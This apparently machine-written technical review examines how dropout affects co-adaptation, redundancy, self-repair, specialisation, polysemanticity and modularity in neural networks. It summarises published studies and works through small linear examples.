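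Without dropout, both units learn from the same examples and the same errors, so they pick up nearly the same remainder. With dropout, each unit trains on a fraction $\theta$ of the examples, and the two train together on a fraction $\theta^2$ of them. Early in training, starting from zero weights, the correlation between the remainders is therefore $\theta^2/\theta=\theta$, which is 1 without dropout and 0.5 when dropout turns off half the units.

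With dropout, each unit also gets fewer updates and so lines up less well with the teacher. In a run with $\theta=0.68$, the gain from more independent errors outweighed this loss, and the test error fell substantially. The best keep probability falls as label noise rises. At a learning rate of 1 in their units, their formula for early training puts it at 0.91 with no label noise, 0.77 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.34 when the standard deviation is 1. However, if the learning rate is tuned as well, the best early keep probability is 1, since slower learning also limits how much noise the units fit.

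Cogswell and colleagues found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-100, dropout and a larger training set each reduced both overfitting and the covariance between hidden units. Covariance depends on the size of the activations as well as on how closely they move together. If two units' outputs both halve, their covariance falls to a quarter but their correlation doesn't change. Srivastava and colleagues had found that dropout lowers activations, which may explain part of the reduction in covariance.

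To find out whether lower covariance itself helps, Cogswell and colleagues added a penalty, DeCov, on the squared covariances between different units in a layer. The test accuracies were:

| Dataset | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 77.5% | 79.7% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.5% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 45.1% |

On CIFAR-100, the gains were 5.0 points for dropout, 1.8 for DeCov and 6.6 for the two together. If dropout worked mainly by lowering covariance, these gains would overlap much more. On ImageNet, with the AlexNet architecture, dropout alone usually gave the best accuracy. Adding DeCov while fine-tuning networks already trained with dropout did not improve accuracy and sometimes slightly reduced it. Cogswell and colleagues suspect that DeCov may work against the activations that dropout produces. We would expect this if those activations contain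 useful duplicates.

Shen, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Dropout*, replaced the zeros and ones of the mask with values drawn from a uniform or Gaussian distribution, and reported that this prevents co-adaptation better than ordinary dropout. Their evidence is the covariance between the sums of two receiving units, which for a fixed input is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_i,y_l)=\lambda\sum_j w_{ij}w_{lj}x_j^2.$$

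For the two receiving units in this report's first worked example, it comes to $0+8-2-9=-3$ at $\lambda=1$. Shen and colleagues ran ten images through a trained network 10,000 times each, with new masks every time, and found covariances closer to zero with the continuous masks.

But with the image held fixed, all the variation comes from the mask, so the covariance measures how far two units receive the same random disturbance. It would exist even if they had learned unrelated features, and it shrinks whenever the noise is weaker. A mask value between 0 and 1 with mean 0.5 has the largest variance when it is always 0 or 1, as in ordinary dropout. The continuous masks were kept within that range, so their noise was weaker. Uniform masks correspond to $\lambda=1/3$. They lowered the error on MNIST from 1.06% with ordinary dropout to 0.96%, but the covariances don't show that less co-adaptation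 was the reason.

### Shared signal, shared noise and cancellation

These findings conflict much less once we separate the kinds of dependence that the researchers measured.

| Study | Quantity measured | Kind of dependence | Effect of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Correlation between feature maps over images | Mostly shared signal | Slightly higher |
| Proca and colleagues | Information that either of two neurons supplies | Shared signal | Higher |
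| Zhang and Xu | Directions of incoming weights | Shared signal | Fewer directions |
| Mori and Mignacco | Overlap of the parts of the weights fitted to noise | Shared errors from the training data | Lower |
| Shen and colleagues | Covariance over masks for one image | Shared noise from the mask | Lower when the noise is weaker |
| Cogswell and colleagues | Covariance over images | Shared signal and errors, mixed with activation size | Lower |

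Dropout leads units to encode the same information useful for the task. It also leads them to make fewer of the same accidental errors, because they train on partly different examples. Both effects can occur in the same layer.

None of these studies measured cancellation separately from duplication. Absolute correlation can't distinguish them because both raise it, to 0.6 for the cancelling pair and 1 for the copies. If dropout replaced cancelling pairs with copies, the average absolute correlation would rise only a little. That could help explain the small increase in Zhang and colleagues' networks, but they did not test it.

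Low pairwise correlation doesn't rule out redundancy either. *An ETF view of Dropout regularization* (2018) considers a linear encoder that turns 75 numbers into 150 and loses a random part of them to dropout. The decoder is told which outputs survived and solves for the input again each time. The paper conjectures that the best encoder is an equiangular tight frame, a set of directions in which every pair overlaps equally and as little as possible. With 150 directions in a 75-dimensional space, the overlap would be about 0.08. No output is nearly a copy of another, but there are twice as many outputs as inputs, so most of the signal can survive the loss of many outputs.

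Srivastava and colleagues had this kind of cleverer code in mind when they called copying a poor solution. But it needs a decoder that adapts to each mask, and the linear networks that favour copies use the same outgoing weights for every mask. The evidence for the conjecture is modest. When the researchers trained such an encoder, reconstruction error and overlap fell together, but neither reached the value for an equiangular tight frame.

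### Removing units after training

Ablation, the removal of parts of a trained network, tests redundancy more directly than correlation does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set the outputs of more and more units to zero and recorded how fast accuracy fell. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and CIFAR-10 training data, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

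Dropout should make a network less sensitive to losing units, since it removes units throughout training, but Morcos and colleagues predicted a limit to this effect. A network that memorises can withstand dropout by copying each piece of information to a few other units, and training doesn't push it to make more copies than the dropout rate requires. If two units hold the same information, dropout at a rate of 0.1 removes both only 1% of the time, while a test that removes half the units removes both 25% of the time.

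Morcos et al. (2018) trained networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using either true or random labels. All the networks lost little training accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate. Beyond it, the networks trained on random labels deteriorated quickly, while those trained on true labels held up much better, and about equally well at all three rates. This fits the argument that a network copies memorised information only as many times as it needs to withstand dropout. When a network learns real patterns in the data, its robustness seems to come mostly from something other than dropout, at least on a task as easy as MNIST.

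Batch normalisation, which removes no units, also made networks on CIFAR-10 consistently more robust to ablation. It lowered class selectivity (how much more a unit responds to one class than to the others) but raised the total information each unit carried about the class. So a network can spread information across units without dropout.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that single units in image networks matter little for overall accuracy but do matter for the accuracy of particular classes. As a comparison, the researchers applied a random rotation to the units' activations, which gives new directions that carry the same information. Removing one of these directions affected the classes more evenly than removing a real unit. A unit that looks redundant when judged by overall accuracy may therefore be important for a few classes.

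### Self-repair without dropout

Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the network may respond to the damage. Earlier researchers had found "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small, a language model trained with dropout. Attention heads move information between words, and backup heads take over when other heads are missing. A natural hypothesis was that dropout had trained them to do this.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts whose answer is a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original answer.

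Removing an attention layer that mattered for the answer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers (layers of ordinary neurons) normally lower the score of the leading answer, but they lowered it less after the removal. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together offset about 70% of the resulting drop in that score.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, so a network can learn self-repair without it. They conclude that this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout may still have played a part in GPT-2 Small, and it might strengthen self-repair in Chinchilla. Testing this would take a comparison of models that differ only in dropout. McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that if gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training, this would act as a "natural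 dropout" and make backups useful.

Self-repair also differs from the copying that dropout favours, because copies share the work all the time, while much of a backup's contribution appears only when the original is missing. Part of the 70% also comes from later layers cancelling less when there is less to cancel, rather than from backups.

Cancellation between layers is common in intact models too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for additions in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly cancelled what the previous one added.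 Layers further apart mostly did not oppose each other. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, and then grew stronger.

The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, which both have dropout after the attention and MLP blocks. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be the reason. The penalty's formula supports this, since it gives a penalty 181 times as large for contributions of 10 and −9 as for a single contribution of 1. But GPT-2 and Phi differ from the other five families in other ways too, and the penalty is fairly weak at GPT-2's dropout rate of 0.1.

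## When dropout favours shared units over specialised ones

A hidden unit is specialised if removing it changes the network's output on only one task, and shared if removing it changes the output on several. Suppose each output of the linear network $y=UV^\top x$ is a separate task, and the inputs are white. Removing hidden unit $i$ subtracts $u_{ki}h_i$ from output $k$, which has mean square $u_{ki}^2\|v_i\|^2$. A unit is therefore specialised when only one of its outgoing weights is non-zero.

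These changes sum over the tasks to $\|u_i\|^2\|v_i\|^2$, unit $i$'s term in the dropout penalty. If the network fits its targets exactly, the penalty equals $\lambda$ times the total error from removing each unit in turn. So among networks that compute the same function, dropout favours the one with the smallest total error when its units are removed one at a time.

### Two tasks and two units

The target matrix in the earlier example multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 1, which gives the network a strong task and a weak one. The numbers below illustrate the formula and don't come from an experiment. With two hidden units, the network can use a separate unit for each task or share both units across both tasks.

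| Network | Unit removed | Error on the strong task | Error on the weak task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Specialists | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared units | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Shared units | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The specialists' errors add up to $9+1=10$ and the shared units' to $4+4=8$, so dropout favours sharing. These totals match the two penalties found earlier. Only the strong task benefits, with its total falling from 9 to 6. The weak task's total doubles from 1 to 2, because its signal now depends on two units that mostly carry the strong task's signal.

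A rotation of the hidden units turns one network into the other. The specialists' weight vectors, incoming and outgoing alike, are $(1.73,0)$ for unit 1 and $(0,1)$ for unit 2. After a rotation by an angle $\varphi$ they become

$$(1.73\cos\varphi,\ \sin\varphi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(-1.73\sin\varphi,\ \cos\varphi),$$

with squared norms $2+\cos2\varphi$ and $2-\cos2\varphi$. The network's function stays the same at every angle, while the penalty is

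$$\lambda\,(8+2\cos^2 2\varphi).$$

| Rotation | Squared norms | Penalty (in units of $\lambda$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 and 1 | 10 |
| 15° | 2.87 and 1.13 | 9.5 |
| 30° | 2.5 and 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° | 2 and 2 | 8 |

Perfect specialists, at 0°, sit at the top of the curve. The slope there is zero, so gradient descent starting exactly at 0° would stay there, but after even the slightest mixing it would move towards 45°. For autoencoders with $U=V$, Mianjy and colleagues prove that if the noise is weak enough, every stationary point that isn't a global minimum has a downhill direction of this kind. For two units and strengths of 3 and 1, their condition requires a keep probability above one half.

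The result is the same if training can shrink the strengths to reduce the noise. At $\theta=0.8$, the best pair of specialists has a total loss of 2.0 and the best shared pair has 1.6. At $\theta=0.5$, the best network gives up the weak task, and both units are specialised again, as copies of each other. Heavy dropout can therefore remove sharing by making the network give up a task.

### When specialists do equally well

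With four units, three can specialise in the strong task and one in the weak task. Each then carries a load of 1, and the penalty is $4\lambda$. Four shared units, each carrying a quarter of the total strength of 4, have the same penalty. The two networks also have the same error on each task, 3 on the strong one and 1 on the weak one. Specialists and shared units also have equal penalties when there are two units and two tasks of equal strength. If both strengths are 2, the penalty is $8\lambda$ in either case.

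Specialists can form an equalised network whenever each task's share of the units equals its share of the total strength.

| Hidden units | Best split (strong, weak) | Specialists' penalty | Lowest possible penalty | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1 | 10 | 8 | 25% |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 5.5 | 5.33 | 3% |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4, 1 | 3.25 | 3.2 | 2% |
| 6 | 4, 2 | 2.75 | 2.67 | 3% |
| 100 | 75, 25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

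The excess comes from rounding, since each task must have a whole number of specialists. It matters in a layer with about as many units as tasks and almost vanishes in a wide layer. So for tasks that use separate inputs and separate outputs, dropout favours sharing only when the network can't assign specialists in proportion.

Sharing units lowers the penalty when tasks overlap. Suppose two tasks need the same input with strength 1, and the layer has $r$ units. If half the units serve each task, each unit contributes $2/r$, and the penalty is $\lambda r(2/r)^2=4\lambda/r$. If every unit instead sends $1/r$ to both outputs, its outgoing norm is $\sqrt2/r$ and the penalty is $2\lambda/r$. In this case sharing halves the penalty at any width, because each task gets twice as many copies of its signal. The advantage is smaller when the tasks overlap only partly. Sharing lowers the penalty by 7%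 when the two tasks' input patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and by 28% at 0.9.

### ReLU units

With ReLU units, the rotation can make the network compute the wrong function, and then the lower penalty doesn't help. In the 45° network, unit 2 has incoming weights $(-1.22,0.71)$, so for the input $(1,0)$ its sum is negative and the ReLU outputs 0. Only unit 1 contributes, so the network outputs $(1.5,0.87)$ instead of the target $(3,0)$.

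Copying a unit, by contrast, works for any nonlinear function. If $n$ units have the same incoming weights and each takes $1/n$ of the original's outgoing weights, the output doesn't change. By the penalty formula, which *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) also derives for autoencoders, copying divides the unit's penalty term by $n$. A wide ReLU layer can even out its loads by making more copies of the units specialised for strong features, without any sharing between unrelated tasks. This requires spare units, so a narrow ReLU layer can't equalise its loads by either rotation or copying. The advantage of sharing between tasks that need the same feature applies fully to ReLU units, because it depends only on the outgoing weights.

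Copies of a hidden unit help because dropout disturbs each one independently, so averaging them reduces the noise. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, instead added Gaussian noise to the inputs of ReLU networks. Two units with identical incoming weights then receive the same noise, and averaging them removes none of it. In their derivation, the noise adds to the loss, for each pair of active units, a term that grows with the similarity of their incoming weights. Training reduces these terms by giving units different features and keeping most units off most of the time.

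Experiments by Bricken and colleagues agree with the derivations. Autoencoders with 10,000 hidden units used fewer units per image as the noise rose, and many units came to detect edges in particular parts of the image. In a small GPT-2 model with strong noise before each MLP layer, the share of active neurons fell from 17% to 6% in the first layer and from 18% to 2% in the second. Training with noise reduced accuracy in some architectures. An AlexNet trained with noise and then without it reached about 62% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82% for a network that never had noise. The experiments did not compare additive noise with dropout, so the contrast between them rests on the derivations. That contrast suggests that whether noise favours shared or duplicated units depends on whether two copies receive the same noise.

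### The specialisation transition

The linear examples compare finished networks, whereas Mori and Mignacco calculated what happens during training in their student–teacher model. The units are nonlinear, with an S-shaped response, and all the outgoing weights are fixed at 1. The teacher has $M$ hidden units with unrelated incoming weights. Mori and Mignacco call a student unit specialised when its incoming weights line up mainly with one teacher unit. Since the network has a single output, the teacher units take the place of the tasks.

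Early in training, the error plateaus while every student unit lines up equally with all the teacher units. Without dropout, this state is unstable, so small differences between the student units grow until each follows its own teacher unit.

To find out how dropout changes this, they took a student with a small learning rate and as many units as the teacher, and calculated how tiny deviations from the plateau evolve. Four quantities describe the deviation: a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit, its overlap with the other teacher units, its squared norm, and its overlap with other student units. A $4\times4$ matrix that depends only on $M$ and $\theta$ determines their rates of change. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, the deviations die out and the student stays on the plateau. If one has a positive real part, the student leaves the plateau.

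The result is a phase diagram with the number of teacher units on one axis and the keep probability on the other, and a single line of critical values divides it. Student units specialise above the line, but below it they remain shared however long training lasts. Numerical solutions of the full training equations, with a learning rate of 0.01 and no label noise, agreed closely with the line. Even above the line, the student's units do not match the teacher's exactly.

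If the units were linear, copies would do better than specialists here, as in any linear network with one output. For two unrelated teacher units, two copies would have half the penalty of two specialists. Specialising helps only because the units are nonlinear, and the benefit is small. By Mori and Mignacco's formula, with two teacher units and no dropout, the error on the plateau is 0.012, about 3.5% of the 0.333 error of a student that always outputs 0. A moderate amount of dropout noise could outweigh the benefit of removing this remaining error. This is a conjecture from the linear case, and the fixed outgoing weights may also matter, since they prevent a student unit from rescaling its contribution.

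Whether specialisation is worth having depends on the labels. Mori and Mignacco followed a student with two units and a teacher with one, where specialising means that one student unit takes over the function and the other falls silent. They compared keep probabilities between 0.7 and 1:

- With label noise of standard deviation 0.1, little or no dropout was best throughout training.
- With a standard deviation of 1, a keep probability of 0.96 let the student specialise, but its error stayed above that of an unspecialised student trained at 0.7.
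- With a standard deviation of 0.7, the lower keep probabilities were better before the transition, and the higher ones were better in a run long enough to pass it.

With noisy labels, the errors of two units doing the same job partly cancel, as described earlier, but a specialised unit working alone doesn't get this benefit. The calculation covers only networks with one hidden layer that are never trained on the same example twice, so it doesn't show whether a deep network has a critical value or where it would lie.

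### Codes that survive dropout

Srivastava and colleagues pointed out that copies are a wasteful form of redundancy. Marshall and Kirchner argue in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) that a network trained with dropout should use more efficient codes, and that these codes make neurons polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features.

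The paper compares three ways to encode features in a layer. In a monosemantic code, each neuron stands for one feature. In a superposed code, the layer represents more features than it has neurons. In a redundant polysemantic code, each feature is spread over several neurons and each neuron takes part in several features, with enough overlap to reconstruct what dropout removes.

The redundant code needs fewer neurons than plain copying. For example, a layer may have to carry two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and keep both if any one neuron is lost. If each neuron holds only $a$ or only $b$, this takes four neurons, two for each number. Three are enough if they hold $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, because $a$ and $b$ can be recovered from any two of them. The neuron that holds $a+b$ is polysemantic.

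Marshall and Kirchner express the benefit as channel capacity, the number of bits a layer can reliably transmit. Let $C$ be the capacity without dropout. A code without redundancy loses a share $1-\theta$ of its information at every dropout layer, so after $N$ layers

$$C_{\text{no redundancy}}\approx C\,\theta^N,\qquad\text{whereas}\qquad C_{\text{redundant}}\approx C\,\theta.$$

With redundancy, each layer can repair the damage before passing the information on, so the cost arises only once.

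| Keep probability | Dropout layers | Capacity left without redundancy | With redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1% | 50% |

The proof compares dropout to an erasure channel, a standard model in which some symbols arrive marked as missing. An erasure channel that passes a share $\theta$ of its symbols has capacity $C\theta$. Dropout can't have a higher capacity, because replacing each missing symbol with 0 turns an erasure channel into dropout. Its capacity is almost as high if undropped neurons never output exactly 0, since every 0 then marks a dropped neuron. For a neuron with 8 bits of precision, avoiding 0 reduces capacity by only about 0.006 bits.

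However, ReLU neurons often output exactly 0, so the next layer receives the same input from a silent neuron as from a dropped one. In the extreme case of a neuron that is only on or off, the capacity at $\theta=0.5$ is 0.32 bits, compared with 0.5 bits if the next layer also received the dropout mask.

The formulas also assume the best possible decoder. Like the equiangular tight frame, the three-neuron code needs a decoder that adapts to each mask, and a single set of outgoing weights can't adapt. For independent $a$ and $b$ with mean square 1, the best fixed weights that reproduce both numbers have a penalty of $1.5\lambda$. Two copies of $a$ and a single $b$ give the same penalty, so the three-neuron code has no advantage with a linear readout. Later nonlinear layers could do better, but they would have to learn the decoding.

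A monosemantic layer can also avoid the exponential loss by keeping two copies of each feature. If each layer rebuilds both copies from whichever survive, about 90% of the features get through ten layers at $\theta=0.9$. But the layer carries only half as many features, so it retains 45% of the capacity instead of 90%. The theorem therefore shows that polysemantic codes are more efficient under dropout, but whether training finds them is an empirical question.

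Marshall and Kirchner offer two pieces of evidence. They trained a very deep network only to preserve its input under dropout, and found that information did not decay exponentially with depth. They also trained an image autoencoder on CIFAR-10 at several dropout rates and measured how the variance of each layer's activations was divided among independent directions. With more dropout, the variance was generally concentrated in fewer directions, and in later layers it fell off in a step, as it would in a code that uses only some of the available directions.

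This is good evidence of redundancy, but it can't distinguish polysemantic codes from copies, because ten copies of one neuron also put all their variance in one direction. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change how much variance each independent direction has, so this kind of measurement can't show whether individual neurons respond to one feature or several.

### Neurons that serve several features by chance

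Neurons can also become polysemantic without noise or a shortage of neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Random starting weights can align one neuron with two unrelated features by chance, and training then strengthens both connections. They show with theory and experiments that either regularisation or noise in the neurons can cause this.

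The number of features that share a neuron can be estimated for an autoencoder with a penalty that pushes each feature onto a single neuron. If each of $n$ features settles on the neuron that suits it best at the start, any two choose the same one of $m$ neurons with probability $1/m$, which gives about $n^2/2m$ collisions. In half of these, the two weights have opposite signs and a ReLU at the output blocks the interference, so training doesn't push the features apart. About $n^2/4m$ collisions therefore remain. With 256 features, that is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The estimate assumes that the two features never occur in the same input. If they often did, they would cancel each other in the shared neuron, and training would tend to separate them.

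Dropout would not undo such a collision, since losing a neuron harms a feature equally whether or not another feature uses that neuron. It could make collisions more common, because it spreads each feature over more neurons. If 256 features each occupy four neurons of their own, they fill a layer of 1,024, and any further copies must share neurons with other features or displace those features. In small networks that learned several tasks at once, dropout lowered the number of features by up to half, according to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025).

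Polysemantic neurons therefore don't imply that a layer is short of space. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, separate two cases by measuring the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets. If $W_i$ is the list of weights with which feature $i$ acts on the neurons, the fraction is

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j(W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

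It equals 1 when the feature doesn't overlap with any other, and falls as features interfere. In the 45° network, the two tasks' lists are $(1.22,-1.22)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$. Their dot product is 0, so each task has a full dimension even though both neurons serve both tasks. In superposition, by contrast, features outnumber neurons and have to overlap. In the model Scherlis and colleagues analysed, which has no dropout, the most important features get a whole dimension each, less important ones share, and the least important get none. Features share dimensions in that model only if they are sparse enough, meaning that each is usually near zero and occasionally large.

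Rotation, redundancy caused by noise, and a shortage of neurons can all produce polysemantic neurons. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have not measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

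## What trained networks show about modules and features under dropout

Network scientists call a group of neurons a module if its members connect strongly to one another and weakly to the rest of the network. Two groups of researchers expected dropout to blur the modules in trained networks, but both found that it made them more distinct. In theory, dropout should blur modules because it penalises an output for relying heavily on a few units and so spreads its weight over many. In the earlier network with two tasks and two hidden units, for example, the two specialists form separate modules, one per task. After the rotation that dropout favours, each hidden unit connects to both inputs and both outputs, so no separate modules remain.

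### Grouping neurons by their weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Every neuron is a point, including the input pixels and the outputs, and the absolute value of the weight between two neurons is the strength of the link between them. An algorithm then divides the neurons into $k$ clusters, and the normalised cut, or n-cut, scores the division:

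$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\frac{\text{weight of the links that leave cluster }c}{\text{total link weight at the neurons of cluster }c}.$$

The denominator counts a link inside the cluster twice, once for each end. Suppose we choose a cluster at random, then choose one of its link ends with probability proportional to the link's weight. The n-cut divided by $k$ is the probability that this link leads out of the cluster, so a low n-cut means a modular network. In the two-task example with $k=2$, the specialists have an n-cut of 0. The best division of the two shared units has an n-cut of 1, so half the link weight crosses between clusters.

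An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reports results for four clusters. The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, then continued training while removing 90% of the weights. They applied dropout to every layer except the output, at a rate of 0.5 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.2, because the network learned nothing at 0.5. As a baseline, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and computed the n-cut of each shuffled network. The n-cuts below are means over ten trained networks per condition.

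| Dataset | n-cut without dropout | n-cut with dropout | More modular than all shuffles, without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 1.84 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.88 | 1.73 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 1.84 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Dropout made trained networks consistently but only slightly more modular. On MNIST, it lowered the chance that a link leads out of its cluster from 50% to 46%, compared with 58% to 61% in networks with random starting weights. The 2020 paper describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic". Dropout also lowered test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 89.3% to 86.9%, so the more modular networks were not better classifiers.

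With twelve clusters, the main setting of the 2021 version, dropout lowered the n-cut of pruned networks from 8.88 to 8.35 on MNIST and from 8.69 to 8.11 on Fashion-MNIST. Before pruning, the differences were much smaller, at 10.02 against 9.97 on MNIST and 9.88 against 9.70 on Fashion-MNIST, so most of the effect appears only after the weak weights are removed. The researchers also shuffled the surviving weights among the positions left after pruning. In dropout networks, these shuffles had much lower n-cuts than full shuffles, so much of the modularity comes from which connections survive.

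The 2021 version adds several limits:

- **Convolutional networks.** In small image networks with three convolutional layers, no pruned network was more modular than all its shuffles, with or without dropout.
- **Pruning.** A larger network of the VGG type, trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout, had an n-cut of 6.34 after pruning, against 7.98 for its shuffles. Without pruning, its n-cut was 8.84, higher than the 8.28 of its shuffles and the 8.19 of a network trained without dropout.
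- **Number of clusters.** The results for 4, 7 and 10 clusters agreed with those for 12. With only 2 clusters, no network was more modular than all its shuffles.
- **Learning.** On 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, all ten networks without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more modular than their shuffles. The dropout networks reached only 21% training accuracy on average, and six of ten passed the same test. Dropout did not promote modularity where it prevented learning.

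### Grouping units by what they do

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared units by their behaviour instead of their weights. They expected dropout to lower modularity by spreading each function over many units, an L1 penalty to raise it, and an L2 penalty to leave it about the same.

Researchers trained 270 networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. The networks covered 30 settings with nine runs each, including 14 dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.7 and a range of L1 and L2 strengths. The researchers discarded the 21 networks with test accuracy below 80%, leaving 249.

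They measured the similarity of every pair of units in a layer in four ways. Two measures were upstream, based on what drives the units, and tested whether their outputs vary together over the test images and whether they are sensitive to the same pixels. The other two were downstream, based on what the units affect, and tested whether they change the network's outputs in the same way and whether their effects on the loss interact. Each measure had a raw and a rescaled version, making eight in all.

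A search algorithm then looked for the division into clusters with the highest modularity score,

$$Q=\sum_c\left(s_c-a_c^2\right).$$

Here $s_c$ is the share of the layer's total similarity that lies between units within cluster $c$, and $a_c$ is the share that involves units of cluster $c$, counting half of the cluster's similarity with other clusters. $a_c^2$ is the share that would fall inside the cluster by chance. A high $Q$, unlike a high n-cut, means a modular layer.

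Dropout raised $Q$ more than either weight penalty. The effect was strongest for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. The L2 penalty also raised $Q$, contrary to the prediction, and the L1 penalty had a surprisingly weak effect. The number of clusters hardly changed with dropout, staying between about two and six, as in untrained networks. Lange and colleagues suspect that the number reflects the MNIST images more than the training.

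With the number of clusters fixed, $Q$ can rise only if similarity inside clusters grows relative to similarity between them. Suppose 64 units form four equal clusters, with a similarity of 0.5 inside a cluster and 0.25 between clusters. Then $Q$ is 0.13. If the similarity inside clusters rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, $Q$ is 0.28. Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout makes the units within each cluster behave like near-copies of one another, which fits the higher redundancy that Proca and colleagues measured. Lange and colleagues suggest that copying may also explain the lower n-cuts, because copies get input from the same neurons and send output to the same neurons, and so fall into one cluster of the weight graph.

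They inferred the copying from the similarity scores and did not test it by removing units. Their measures use absolute values, which can't distinguish copies from pairs of units that cancel each other, but the dropout penalty makes copies the more likely explanation.

### Whether a group of copies is a task module

An engineer's module does one job that other modules don't do, but a group of copies doesn't have to. In the linear networks of the previous section, a group of copies could serve one task or, when tasks overlapped, several at once, and both kinds of group raise $Q$ in the same way. Lange and colleagues say that the rise in $Q$ under dropout has little to do with the everyday meaning of "module".

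Their comparison of the eight measures supports the same conclusion. Measures of the same kind usually grouped units similarly, but the groupings from upstream and downstream measures had little in common, and training narrowed this gap only slightly. Units with the same incoming and outgoing weights would count as similar on both kinds of measure, so the difference suggests that the clusters contain only partial copies, or units that respond alike but contribute to different outputs.

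Filan and colleagues ran a more direct test of whether clusters correspond to kinds of input. They mixed MNIST digits with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If separate parts of a network specialised in separate kinds of image, a network trained on the mixture should be more modular than one trained on either dataset alone. The n-cuts with twelve clusters after pruning were:

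| Training data | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 8.88 | 8.35 |
| Lines only | 7.36 | 6.85 |
| Mixture, every class containing both | 7.96 | 6.93 |
| Mixture, five classes of each kind | 8.26 | 7.78 |

With and without dropout, the results for every mixture of the two datasets fell between those for the pure datasets. This counts against the idea that the clusters are task modules, although a weakness of the test is that, with dropout, the networks trained only on lines classified just 30% of the test images correctly.

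A second test gave some support to the idea. Each image showed two digits side by side. In one version, the correct answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. In the other, both halves showed the same digit, and the answer was that digit. Compared with their own shuffles, networks trained on the sums were more modular. Their absolute n-cut was lower for digits (8.46 against 8.92) but higher for the equivalent task with clothing (8.64 against 8.45). The researchers did not vary dropout in this test.

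Removing a cluster and measuring the damage to each task would settle the question for a particular network. The 2020 paper reports part of this test. The researchers divided a dropout network trained on Fashion-MNIST into ten clusters and silenced the part of each cluster that lay in a given layer. They called a part important if it made up at least 5% of the layer, silencing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and the drop was greater than for any of 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer. Many parts were too small to qualify, or silencing them caused a statistically significant but tiny drop. Several did qualify, so the clusters have some functional meaning. But the researchers measured accuracy over all ten clothing classes together, so they couldn't tell a part that handles only shoes from one that all ten classes use a little.

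### Fewer features, each spread more widely

The number of features a layer holds is distinct from how its units group together. *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, by Bereska and colleagues, reports how dropout changes that number in small networks that learn three tasks at once.

Each input has 15 bits. Three indicate which task is active, and each task has four of the other twelve. The correct answer is 1 if the active task's four bits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The networks had one hidden layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 ReLU units, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

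To count the features, Bereska and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden layer's activations. This is a second network that rebuilds the activations from a longer list of numbers, under a penalty that keeps most of the list at zero. Each entry in the list stands for one feature. They added up each entry's activity over many inputs and divided by the total, which gives feature $i$ a share $p_i$. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

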